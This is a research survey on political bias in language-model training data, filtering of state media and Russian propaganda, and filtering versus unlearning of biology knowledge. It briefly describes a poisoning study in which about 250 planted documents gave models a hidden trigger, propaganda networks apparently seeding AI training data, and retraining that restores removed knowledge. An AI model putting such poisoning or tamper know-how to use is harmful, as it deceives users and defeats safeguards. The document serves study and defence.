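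For each case, the researchers searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords such as "lethal injection" or the names of the parties. Llama 3 then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). In Dolma, documents about the ruling that protects gay employees from dismissal averaged 4.75, while those about the ruling that upheld lethal injection averaged 2.25. The researchers then asked eight chat models the survey questions, 30 times per case, and compared the answers with the documents' ratings.

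Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, their own pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those across policy areas, but they rest on 32 specific questions instead of eight broad ones. The models generally resembled the corpora more than they resembled the public, Democrats, Republicans or the Court. The larger version of Llama 3 was an exception, because its correlation with Democrats (0.48) was statistically indistinguishable from its correlation with its presumed corpus (0.53). Two older models, which had few significant correlations, were also exceptions.

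Here too, models matched corpora that weren't their own. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two other web corpora, although only the two OLMo models are known to have been trained on Dolma. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed. This is probably because all of these corpora draw on the same public web.

Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because one of the two post-training sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

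*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4, a web corpus used to train Google's T5, PaLM and LaMDA models. The researchers had a language model judge documents on 15 contested topics while playing a range of personas, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single viewpoint. C4 leaned clearly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. In OLMo 2's Dolma, by contrast, documents opposing free-market policies outnumber supporting ones by three to one. The two projects chose and labelled their documents differently, so the difference may come from their methods as much as from the corpora.

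The C4 researchers tested how fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, changed the model's answers. They concluded that political bias in web text can carry over into a model. Unlike a comparison of existing models, this kind of experiment can show cause. But it tests the effect of more training on a model that already knows a lot about politics, and a model that had never read about politics might behave quite differently.

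### What filtering would leave behind

Suppose a developer used the audit's classifier to delete every document it labelled left or right. The corpus has one million documents, of which 60,000 lean left and 20,000 lean right, round numbers close to the estimates for Dolma.

| | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60,000 | 20,000 | 3.0 |
| After filtering with the earlier classifier, which finds 66% on each side | 20,400 | 6,800 | 3.0 |
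| After filtering with the 2026 classifier, which finds 59% of left and 75% of right | 24,600 | 5,000 | 4.9 |

The earlier classifier would remove two thirds of the slanted text and leave the imbalance as it was. The 2026 classifier would remove almost as much, but the remainder would be *more* lopsided than the original corpus, because the filter misses left-leaning documents more often. (Either filter would also delete a few documents that it had assigned to the wrong side, so the remainders would be slightly smaller than shown.)

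In general, if the filter removes a share a of the left-leaning documents and a share b of the right-leaning ones, the new ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is the old ratio multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). A filter that removed 75% of the right-leaning documents in this corpus would have to remove about 92% of the left-leaning ones to make it even. It would balance the corpus by detecting right-leaning documents less reliably, which is an odd goal. Deliberately deleting or adding documents until the sides matched would be simpler.

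If a model's lean comes from the amount of slanted text it reads, cutting that text by two thirds should reduce the lean. If it comes from the proportions in the text, the earlier classifier would change nothing and the newer one would make the lean worse. The proportions seem more likely to matter, at least while plenty of text is left, because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce them. Assuming documents of equal length, a corpus of one trillion tokens would keep about 27 billion tokens of slanted text after the earlier filter, which is enough to learn from.

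Filtering would also delete neutral text. In the test on hand-labelled news, the earlier classifier labelled a fifth of the neutral articles as left or right. As a filter, it would have deleted more than 40 neutral articles for every 100 slanted ones. The share of neutral text flagged must be much lower across a whole corpus, since the classifier flagged only about 6% of Dolma and most web pages don't resemble political news. But the losses would be concentrated in ordinary political reporting, which a model needs to describe both sides of a dispute accurately.

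### Where politics ends

Filtering out slanted documents leaves political subjects in the data. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of the documents labelled neutral into topics, and 658 fell under government and elections. A model trained on them would still learn something about parties and parliaments. That suits a developer who wants balance, but keeping political knowledge out of a model would require filtering by subject.

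Topics don't have clear boundaries, however. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) considers two definitions of a political text: one that is about politics, or one that expresses a political opinion. The paper describes the second as ideal, since an encyclopedia article can cover a political topic without taking a side, but uses the first because sorting by opinion is much harder and needs very detailed data. It also reports that existing classifiers for political leaning perform poorly on kinds of text they weren't built for. A filter developed on newspaper articles may therefore do badly on forum posts or novels, which a pretraining corpus also contains.

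Political and nonpolitical texts can share a topic. In the Pile, the audit found a common topic, only among left-leaning documents, whose top words include "food", "meat", "farm" and "animals". Another topic, found only among right-leaning documents, has "Jesus", "church" and "Bible". Texts about meat include recipes for roast beef as well as arguments about climate policy, and some sermons are about forgiveness while others are about abortion. History poses the same problem, since a filter that kept everything about the American Civil War would keep a good deal about race and the powers of the states, but removing it all would leave a model that couldn't explain why the war was fought.

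Political views also leave traces in writing about other things. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) had language models guess people's political alignment from their posts on Reddit and a debating site. Given single texts, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.72 on political topics and 0.61 on general ones, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a classifier to find political passages among the general texts. It removed mainly the texts on which the models had been most confident, so some of the clues came from political passages in conversations about other topics, which sorting by topic alone would have left in.

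### The untested proposal

Ceron and colleagues ended an earlier version of their paper by proposing that developers filter out heavily politicised text, but they hadn't tested the idea. In the 2026 revision, they drop the proposal and instead ask developers to document the political makeup of their data. They say neutrality may be unreachable, because giving every opinion an equal place could mean making room for defences of Nazism. They leave the question of how changing the data would affect a model's stances to future work.

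Others object to filtering on principle. According to an article on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website about earlier research that traced political bias from data to models, filtering out political opinions would amount to censorship and exclude people from political participation. The article describes this as a dilemma, because leaving the opinions in leads to unfair models.

No experiment published by November 2026 appears to have tested how such filtering affects a model's political stance, although the tools exist. *Organize the Web* (2025) provides classifiers that sort web pages into 24 subjects, so a developer can use more or less of each. Ettinger and colleagues set the balance of topics for OLMo 3 with a method called Olmix, which finds a good mixture by training many small models on different ones.

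That kind of tuning can cut political text heavily without anyone intending a political effect. In *Olmix* (2026), web pages about politics make up 9.8% of the available data. One calculated mixture reduces them to 3.5% and another to 1.2%, although the second also raises the share of PDF documents about politics from 0.6% to 3.9%. Neither mixture is necessarily the final recipe for OLMo 3. A developer could run a first test of partial removal by training one model on the original proportions and another on one of these mixtures, then comparing their stances.

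*Topic Over Source* (2025) comes closest to testing removal, although it added pages instead. It pretrained models on data with extra pages on one subject at a time, including politics. With extra politics, the average score on three sets of science questions was 58.4, compared with 58.1 for extra pages chosen at random and 62.0 for extra science. Political pages apparently contribute little to such scores, so a developer might be able to remove many of them without a visible loss on the usual benchmarks. The results cover science, common sense and reading comprehension, but not political stance.

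## State media and partisan text: adding them and filtering them out

Researchers can test whether political text causes a political lean by training a model further on text with a known slant and comparing its answers before and after. Results so far show that the added text does shift the model's answers. There is much less evidence about what happens when a developer removes text from the training data, although one company has done this with Russian state propaganda.

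### Partisan text in small models

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* reported an early experiment of this kind in 2023. The researchers built six text collections of similar size, three from news outlets (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from the forum site Reddit, split the same way. They used a classifier to remove hateful posts because they wanted to study text that wasn't toxic. They then continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection and gave every resulting model the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing at length, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

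Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or from mildly authoritarian to mildly libertarian. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Random answers to this test vary by a point or two, so some of these averages may be noise, but the six-point shift is too large to be.

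The researchers also tried to make RoBERTa politically extreme by training it on more partisan text and for longer. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score moved but stayed far from 10 or −10. They concluded that it is hard to change a model's existing lean. Like the fine-tuning experiment on C4, this one therefore shows little about a model that never read such text.

The added text also affected tasks that don't ask for an opinion. The researchers trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version whose added text was left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on hate speech against white people. The version with right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. These gaps are a point or two, but a company that moderates millions of posts would notice them. In a second task, detecting false claims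 in the news, left-leaning versions were stricter with outlets such as Fox and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning versions did the reverse.

The researchers' main remedy was to combine more perspectives rather than remove some. Pooling the judgments of the partisan versions raised accuracy in detecting false news claims to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best partisan version alone and 88.8% for the original RoBERTa. Each partisan version apparently got some claims right that the others got wrong.

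### How Chinese state media reaches a training corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied a larger model and government-scripted text. They combined 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had published on the central government's instructions with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda" because people also use the latter word to attack media they dislike.

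The researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset in 167 languages. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. For each pair of documents, they counted every sequence of five words and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each of the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted 0.2 or higher as a match. Two assistants checked samples by hand and judged 86% and 95% of the pairs just above that threshold to be copies of each other or of a common source.

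About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents containing particular political keywords, such as the names of leaders and party bodies, and was close to the average among documents about football or the weather.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to other sites, so blocking the known ones wouldn't remove them.

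The companies behind GPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models for memorised text. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, entered the first ten words, and checked whether the models produced the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The companies very probably trained on some of this material, perhaps without knowing it.

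### Training a model on scripted news

To find out what such text does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had previously read very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
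- ordinary web documents from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled the state-coordinated media.

The researchers then trained every copy on the same English question-and-answer examples so that it could respond to questions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with the answer from a copy that had received no extra Chinese text, and picked the one more favourable to China.

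After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. An answer could win the comparison by being only slightly less critical of the government, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were favourable. When GPT-4o rated the answers one at a time, scripted news again had the largest effect. The amount of training text was small, at most 3.3 million tokens, since each example was a passage of no more than 512 tokens.

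Some answers changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The copy trained on other state-controlled news answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system, and the copy trained on ordinary web text still called it autocratic.

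The copy trained on ordinary web text matters most to anyone considering removal, because the researchers had already filtered its data. They had taken out everything that resembled state-coordinated media, and the remaining text still made the model's answers more favourable to China than before, though less so than the scripted news did. Censorship may explain part of this. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* argues that a government that controls what people and newspapers write also changes what is available for training. Chinese speakers may also write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to the state, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, filtering out official text doesn't restore criticism that censorship kept from being published.

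The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of scripted news in ordinary training. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and models are influenced more by the text they are trained on last. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that the new articles made up a large share of its Chinese text. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1. But when they translated the question-and-answer examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect, so even a modest amount of later training can counteract some of it.

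### The comparison across 37 countries

Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT or Claude on different data, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in different languages instead. In the experiment with Llama 2, scripted news had its largest effect on answers in Chinese and smaller effects in languages that share some Chinese characters, such as Japanese. If commercial models work the same way, their answers in a country's own language should depend more on that country's media than their answers in English do.

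A first test with GPT-3.5 fitted this prediction. Nine assistants compared its Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, with the answers translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions on other subjects.

The researchers then chose 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked two GPT models and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, covering the country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or the English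 answers were more favourable. The models in the paper are old, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways. The researchers ruled out one explanation, that some languages just produce warmer answers, because the pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Other causes are harder to exclude. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation of its answers all at once. A developer can also add a national bias in post-training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable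 to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the researchers' prompts, and did so in both English and Chinese.

Together, the studies are good evidence that state-controlled text affects what models write about the state. But as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, none of them shows how a commercial model would answer if its developer had left that text out.

### What a leaky filter leaves behind

The table shows what would be left if a developer tried to remove the 3.1 million matching documents from CulturaX, assuming that each filter deletes nothing else.

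| Filter | Matching documents left | Share of the remaining Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,100,000 | 1.64% |
| Blocks known government and news sites | 2,730,000 | 1.4% |
| Finds 90% of the documents | 310,000 | 0.17% |
| Finds 99% | 31,000 | 0.017% |
| Finds 99.8% | 6,200 | 0.003% |

Even the filter in the last row, which is far better than the classifiers in the corpus audits, would leave about as many documents as the first 6,400 examples in the experiment. But the model was reading only scripted news at that point, while in the filtered corpus scripted news would be one Chinese document in 30,000. A filter that finds 90% of the slanted text would therefore remove most of its effect if the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus, but perhaps very little if it depends on the number of documents.

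Some evidence suggests that the number of documents can matter, and not just their share of the corpus. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by a research group at the Atlantic Council, cites a study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents trained the models to write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, and no other document in the corpus contradicted them. A corpus contains many other documents about the Chinese government, so the share expressing a particular opinion of it probably matters more than the number.

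However, the relevant share is the one within a topic. For the political keyword with the highest match rate, a filter that removes 90% of the matching documents would reduce their share from 24% to about 3%, which is still almost twice their share of the whole corpus before filtering.

DFRLab looked for Russian material in Common Crawl, including pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. Researchers suspect that the network writes mainly for AI systems, since few people visit the sites. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. Even if all of these were in a single monthly release, which has around 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

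DFRLab says this text will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its researchers couldn't test the claim because they used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published.

The researchers could test older material, with mixed results. Given the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, known as Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of those the researchers tried. Pages from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge were mostly archived without their text, which appears only after a browser runs a script. Ordinary quality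 filters and the way some websites are built may therefore already keep out a good deal of propaganda. But failure to reproduce a page doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on it, because models memorise only a small part of their data.

DFRLab recommends filtering data before training because, it argues, only full retraining can repair a model afterwards. Full retraining is necessary to erase what a model learned from its training data, but probably not to change how it answers, since post-training does that.

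### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data for its open language model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. As far as the researchers know, nobody had filtered out this propaganda when training a language model before. They did it in two steps.

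Tilde's team first removed whole websites, in every language. It used public and custom blacklists to remove sites known for disinformation, including the Pravda network. It also removed Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned since March 2022 and sites that national regulators have restricted. Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with the official bans as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice".

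The team still found a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that most of the scripted text in Chinese had spread beyond official sites. The team therefore added a second step, used only for Russian, that filtered documents by subject. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, more than any other human language except English, French, German and Polish.

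Bergmanis and colleagues justify the second step by the restrictions on what people can write in Russia. Since March 2022, anyone there who publicly opposes the war in Ukraine has risked up to 15 years in prison. The state has also effectively banned favourable public comment on LGBT people. Russian web text on these subjects is likely to give a single view because the law suppresses the others, not because Russians agree. They argue that people writing in the other languages can and do express a range of views, so text in those languages needed no such filter.

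The method is much less precise than this argument. A topic cluster groups documents by vocabulary, so an exile's essay against the war would probably fall into the same cluster as a state newspaper column. The filter would then delete both, along with memoirs and local history. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that their filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

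TildeOpen comes close to the experiment that nobody has published, since its makers removed political topics from pretraining data, but only from the Russian text, one of 34 languages. The training data could still include text about the war in Ukraine in other languages, such as Ukrainian, Polish, Latvian or English, so the model is unlikely to lack information about it. The filter may have changed which country's account the model draws on when someone asks about the war in Russian.

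Tilde's team reports no tests of TildeOpen for political bias and warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They explain that no suitable political test exists for most of their languages, and that machine translations of American tests wouldn't measure bias in Latvia or Estonia. They also couldn't afford to train a second version without the filter. Without that version for comparison, anyone who tests TildeOpen now can't tell whether the filter, the other languages or something else produced the result.

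### A test of resistance to propaganda

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports on a 2026 test that covers part of this gap. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, gave 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, all of which TildeOpen supports. Some were neutral, some contained a false assumption, and some were designed to provoke misinformation. The models could not search the web. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning that the model repeated Russian talking points.

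Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 95.2 on the overall scale, and models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. Another Claude model did the scoring, which might have biased the results toward Claude models, although specialists from Propastop, an organisation that monitors disinformation, checked its scoring.

A high score on this test isn't the same as neutrality. AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models* describes the task as pushing back against propaganda narratives, while Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes it as avoiding positions on the topics Russia uses in its propaganda. These abilities differ, since a model that declined every question would avoid taking a position but wouldn't push back on anything.

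A model also needs knowledge to reject a false premise. Suppose a user asks in Russian why the Baltic states chose to join the Soviet Union in 1940. To answer well, a model has to know that Soviet troops had occupied them. A model trained without any text on the subject might accept the premise and invent reasons. Removing propaganda about history could make a model easier to mislead if the filter also removes accurate accounts of the same events. TildeOpen can still learn about them from its text in other languages, which a model trained mainly on Russian would not have.

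Filtering the training data also doesn't protect a model that searches the web. Bergmanis and colleagues cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. DFRLab reports that such claims can reach users through search results, which a developer can block without retraining the model.

### Accuracy, neutrality or a stance of its own

One defence of removing propaganda is that it makes a model more accurate. A neutral model isn't expected to treat the story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which DFRLab calls a Kremlin falsehood, as one side of a reasonable debate. If RT's article is among the few texts on the subject, a model that has memorised it will probably repeat it. This is a good argument for excluding sites that publish fabricated stories. It is weaker when few other people have written about a claim, because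 deleting the false articles may leave the model with no information about it. Adding reliable articles that refute the claim might work better. The argument also doesn't justify deleting whole topics, because a topic isn't true or false.

Tilde's team make a different argument, which comes closer to neutrality. If a government has silenced one side, the surviving text is a biased sample of what people think, and training on it unchanged would carry the government's bias into the model. The topic filter removes all the surviving text on the topic and leaves the model to rely on text from other countries. Adding Russian text by exiles and independent newspapers would correct the bias more directly, although the developer would still have to decide how much to add.

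Critics can reply that choosing whose propaganda to remove is itself political. Tilde filtered topics only in Russian, though the model also learned from 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey ranks low on the press freedom index that Waight and colleagues used. Bergmanis and colleagues don't explain why Turkish text on sensitive subjects didn't need similar filtering. Their case on LGBT topics also rests partly on EU law against discrimination. The value behind that law is reasonable to build into a European model, but many Russians would reject it.

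The legal argument also has limits, because Chinese companies that filter out politically sensitive text can say that they are obeying the law too. TildeOpen's filter is more accountable than a censor's list, since an EU court reviewed and upheld the ban on Russian state media, and Tilde published its method for others to criticise. But that doesn't make the filter neutral between Russia and its neighbours, and Bergmanis and colleagues don't claim that it is.

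Blocking known disinformation sites seems well justified on grounds of accuracy. The topic filter looks more like a stance, though an understandable one. It also has a drawback for people who share that stance. For example, a teacher in Riga might want to explain to a class what Russian state television tells its viewers about the war and why they find it convincing. A model can describe this fairly only if it has learned the arguments, either from the original text or from accurate descriptions of it.

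## Removing biology documents: filtering before training and unlearning afterwards

Tilde couldn't afford to train a second model without its filter, so nobody can measure what the filter changed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained with and without a filter, though theirs removed documents about biology instead of politics. They wanted to stop an open model, which anyone can download and retrain, from helping someone build a biological weapon. Their work is the strongest evidence that filtering pretraining data leaves a lasting gap in what a model knows, but they doubt that filtering works as well on a model's dispositions.

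### What the filter removed

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion were midtraining text with extra science and instructions. The models differed only in their data, so a difference in their scores shows the effect of the filter.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. In the milder versions, a classifier then selected which of the other documents to delete. The strictest version had no classifier and deleted every document with two or more terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

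Most of the deleted text was probably harmless, because the researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little. When they deleted only documents that the classifier scored as more likely unwanted than not, they removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as with their preferred setting.

A political filter might have to remove a similar amount, since pages about politics made up 9.8% of the data in *Olmix*. But a list of terms would probably work less well for politics than it did for virology, which has its own vocabulary.

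### What the models no longer knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to biological weapons. Such tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and for about a third of the questions, three other models all chose the right answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it gives each answer separately. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

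| Training data | Multiple choice | Fill-in | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered by terms alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by terms, with a classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the fill-in questions. Filtering hardly changed scores on the general tests, which covered common sense, reading and exam questions in many subjects, and one filtered model did better than the unfiltered one. A political filter might lower these scores more, because the exam questions include history and law, which overlap with politics much more than with virology.

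The unfiltered model didn't know much about the subject either. The researchers stopped training once it answered half of the original test correctly, and some open models of similar size scored 10 points higher on the fill-in questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a much more capable model would work out the missing facts from the remaining documents.

The researchers also tried replacing knowledge by having another model rewrite the biology papers with false information and adding the results to midtraining. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it sometimes raised the biology scores. They suspect that papers falsified one at a time don't give a model a coherent false belief. Musk's plan to rewrite the training corpus could have the same problem if a model corrected each document separately.

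Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the part of the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. By the same measure, filtering by terms alone in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the above-chance multiple-choice score by 42%.

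In the Anthropic team's tests, the most accurate classifier on sample documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when the team used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the sample documents, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real web pages. A classifier's accuracy on a test set may therefore be a poor predictor of how filtering affects the trained model, which matters for anyone planning a political filter.

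### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text, but a model can learn from short unwanted passages left in place. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a finer method that filters individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while preserving the related subject of biology. A classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. One version replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, while another let the model read them but did not train it to predict them.

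The researchers measured the effect as the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was one 7,000th of the usual amount when they used placeholders and about one 30th when they deleted whole documents. Both methods worked better on larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

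This trend may not continue. The researchers warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, and the models the public uses are far larger than theirs. Even a small increase in the classifier's error rate also made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for this with some loss of other knowledge. Political opinion is harder to classify than medicine, so classifier errors would probably matter more when filtering politics.

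The filtered models gave false answers about medicine, with no warning that they lacked medical knowledge. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model without political knowledge might give false answers about politics in the same way.

Further training can teach a model with this kind of ignorance to decline questions about the missing topic. The researchers trained the models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the others. The model trained without medical *documents* declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the placeholder model had learned to recognise tokens it had never been trained to predict. But it couldn't reliably tell one branch of medicine from another. A model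 trained without political text might therefore learn to decline all political questions, but struggle to decline questions about abortion while still explaining how to register to vote.

### Unlearning and why knowledge returns

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it avoids the expense of pretraining again. A common method trains the model to minimise

L = L(keep) − L(forget)

where each term is the model's average error in predicting one kind of text. Lowering L makes the model worse at the text it should forget while keeping it good at everything else. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity whenever it processes the unwanted subject. In both cases the model stops showing the knowledge, but much of what it learned seems to remain in its parameters.

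*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts internal activity in this way. At first the two worked about equally well. The researchers then trained the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but the scores of the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered. Apparently circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the models, and almost any further training could bring it back.

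The researchers also retrained the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model, and they resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. In a plain-language account of the work, the researchers describe this as resistance and say they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtered model's disadvantage in relearning can disappear or reverse. That finding doesn't change the filtered models' low scores before retraining.

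Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed most clearly that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't show. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. When they later trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

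Tests of political stance could have the same problem. Two models could answer every question identically, even if a little further training would bring back a political lean in one of them. A developer couldn't tell from the test alone whether the lean was gone or only suppressed.

Lee and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to train a new network, starting from random parameters, to copy the outputs of a model that had unlearned Korean. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the old one, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. It had learned from what the old model still did, without access to what the old model had suppressed. If this method works for politics at all, the new model would still copy any lean that showed in the old model's answers.

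Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried a less demanding version that partly scrambles the old model's parameters and then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, it matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it. In a more realistic test on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the method lowered general exam scores by an average of 4.88 points. The researchers think they used too little text to repair the model.

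Unlearning without such a remedy is still fragile. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that studies keep finding this weakness even though the methods are improving rapidly.

### How much text closes the gap

The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies widely between experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much medical text as an unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered model, while the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model.

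*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is the newest comparison, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. It adds a method that keeps the removed documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, uses a training step on some of them to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each of the paper's largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, needed to match an unfiltered model.

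| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the gap about 20 times as durable as filtering alone did, with little loss on general text. But the first row matters most to a developer who only wants to leave documents out. A novel is roughly 100,000 tokens long, and these models were pretrained on about 20 billion.

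This is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models withstood 300 million tokens. The results probably differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. A model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style from one book, but it needs far more text to learn the facts. The models and filters also differed.

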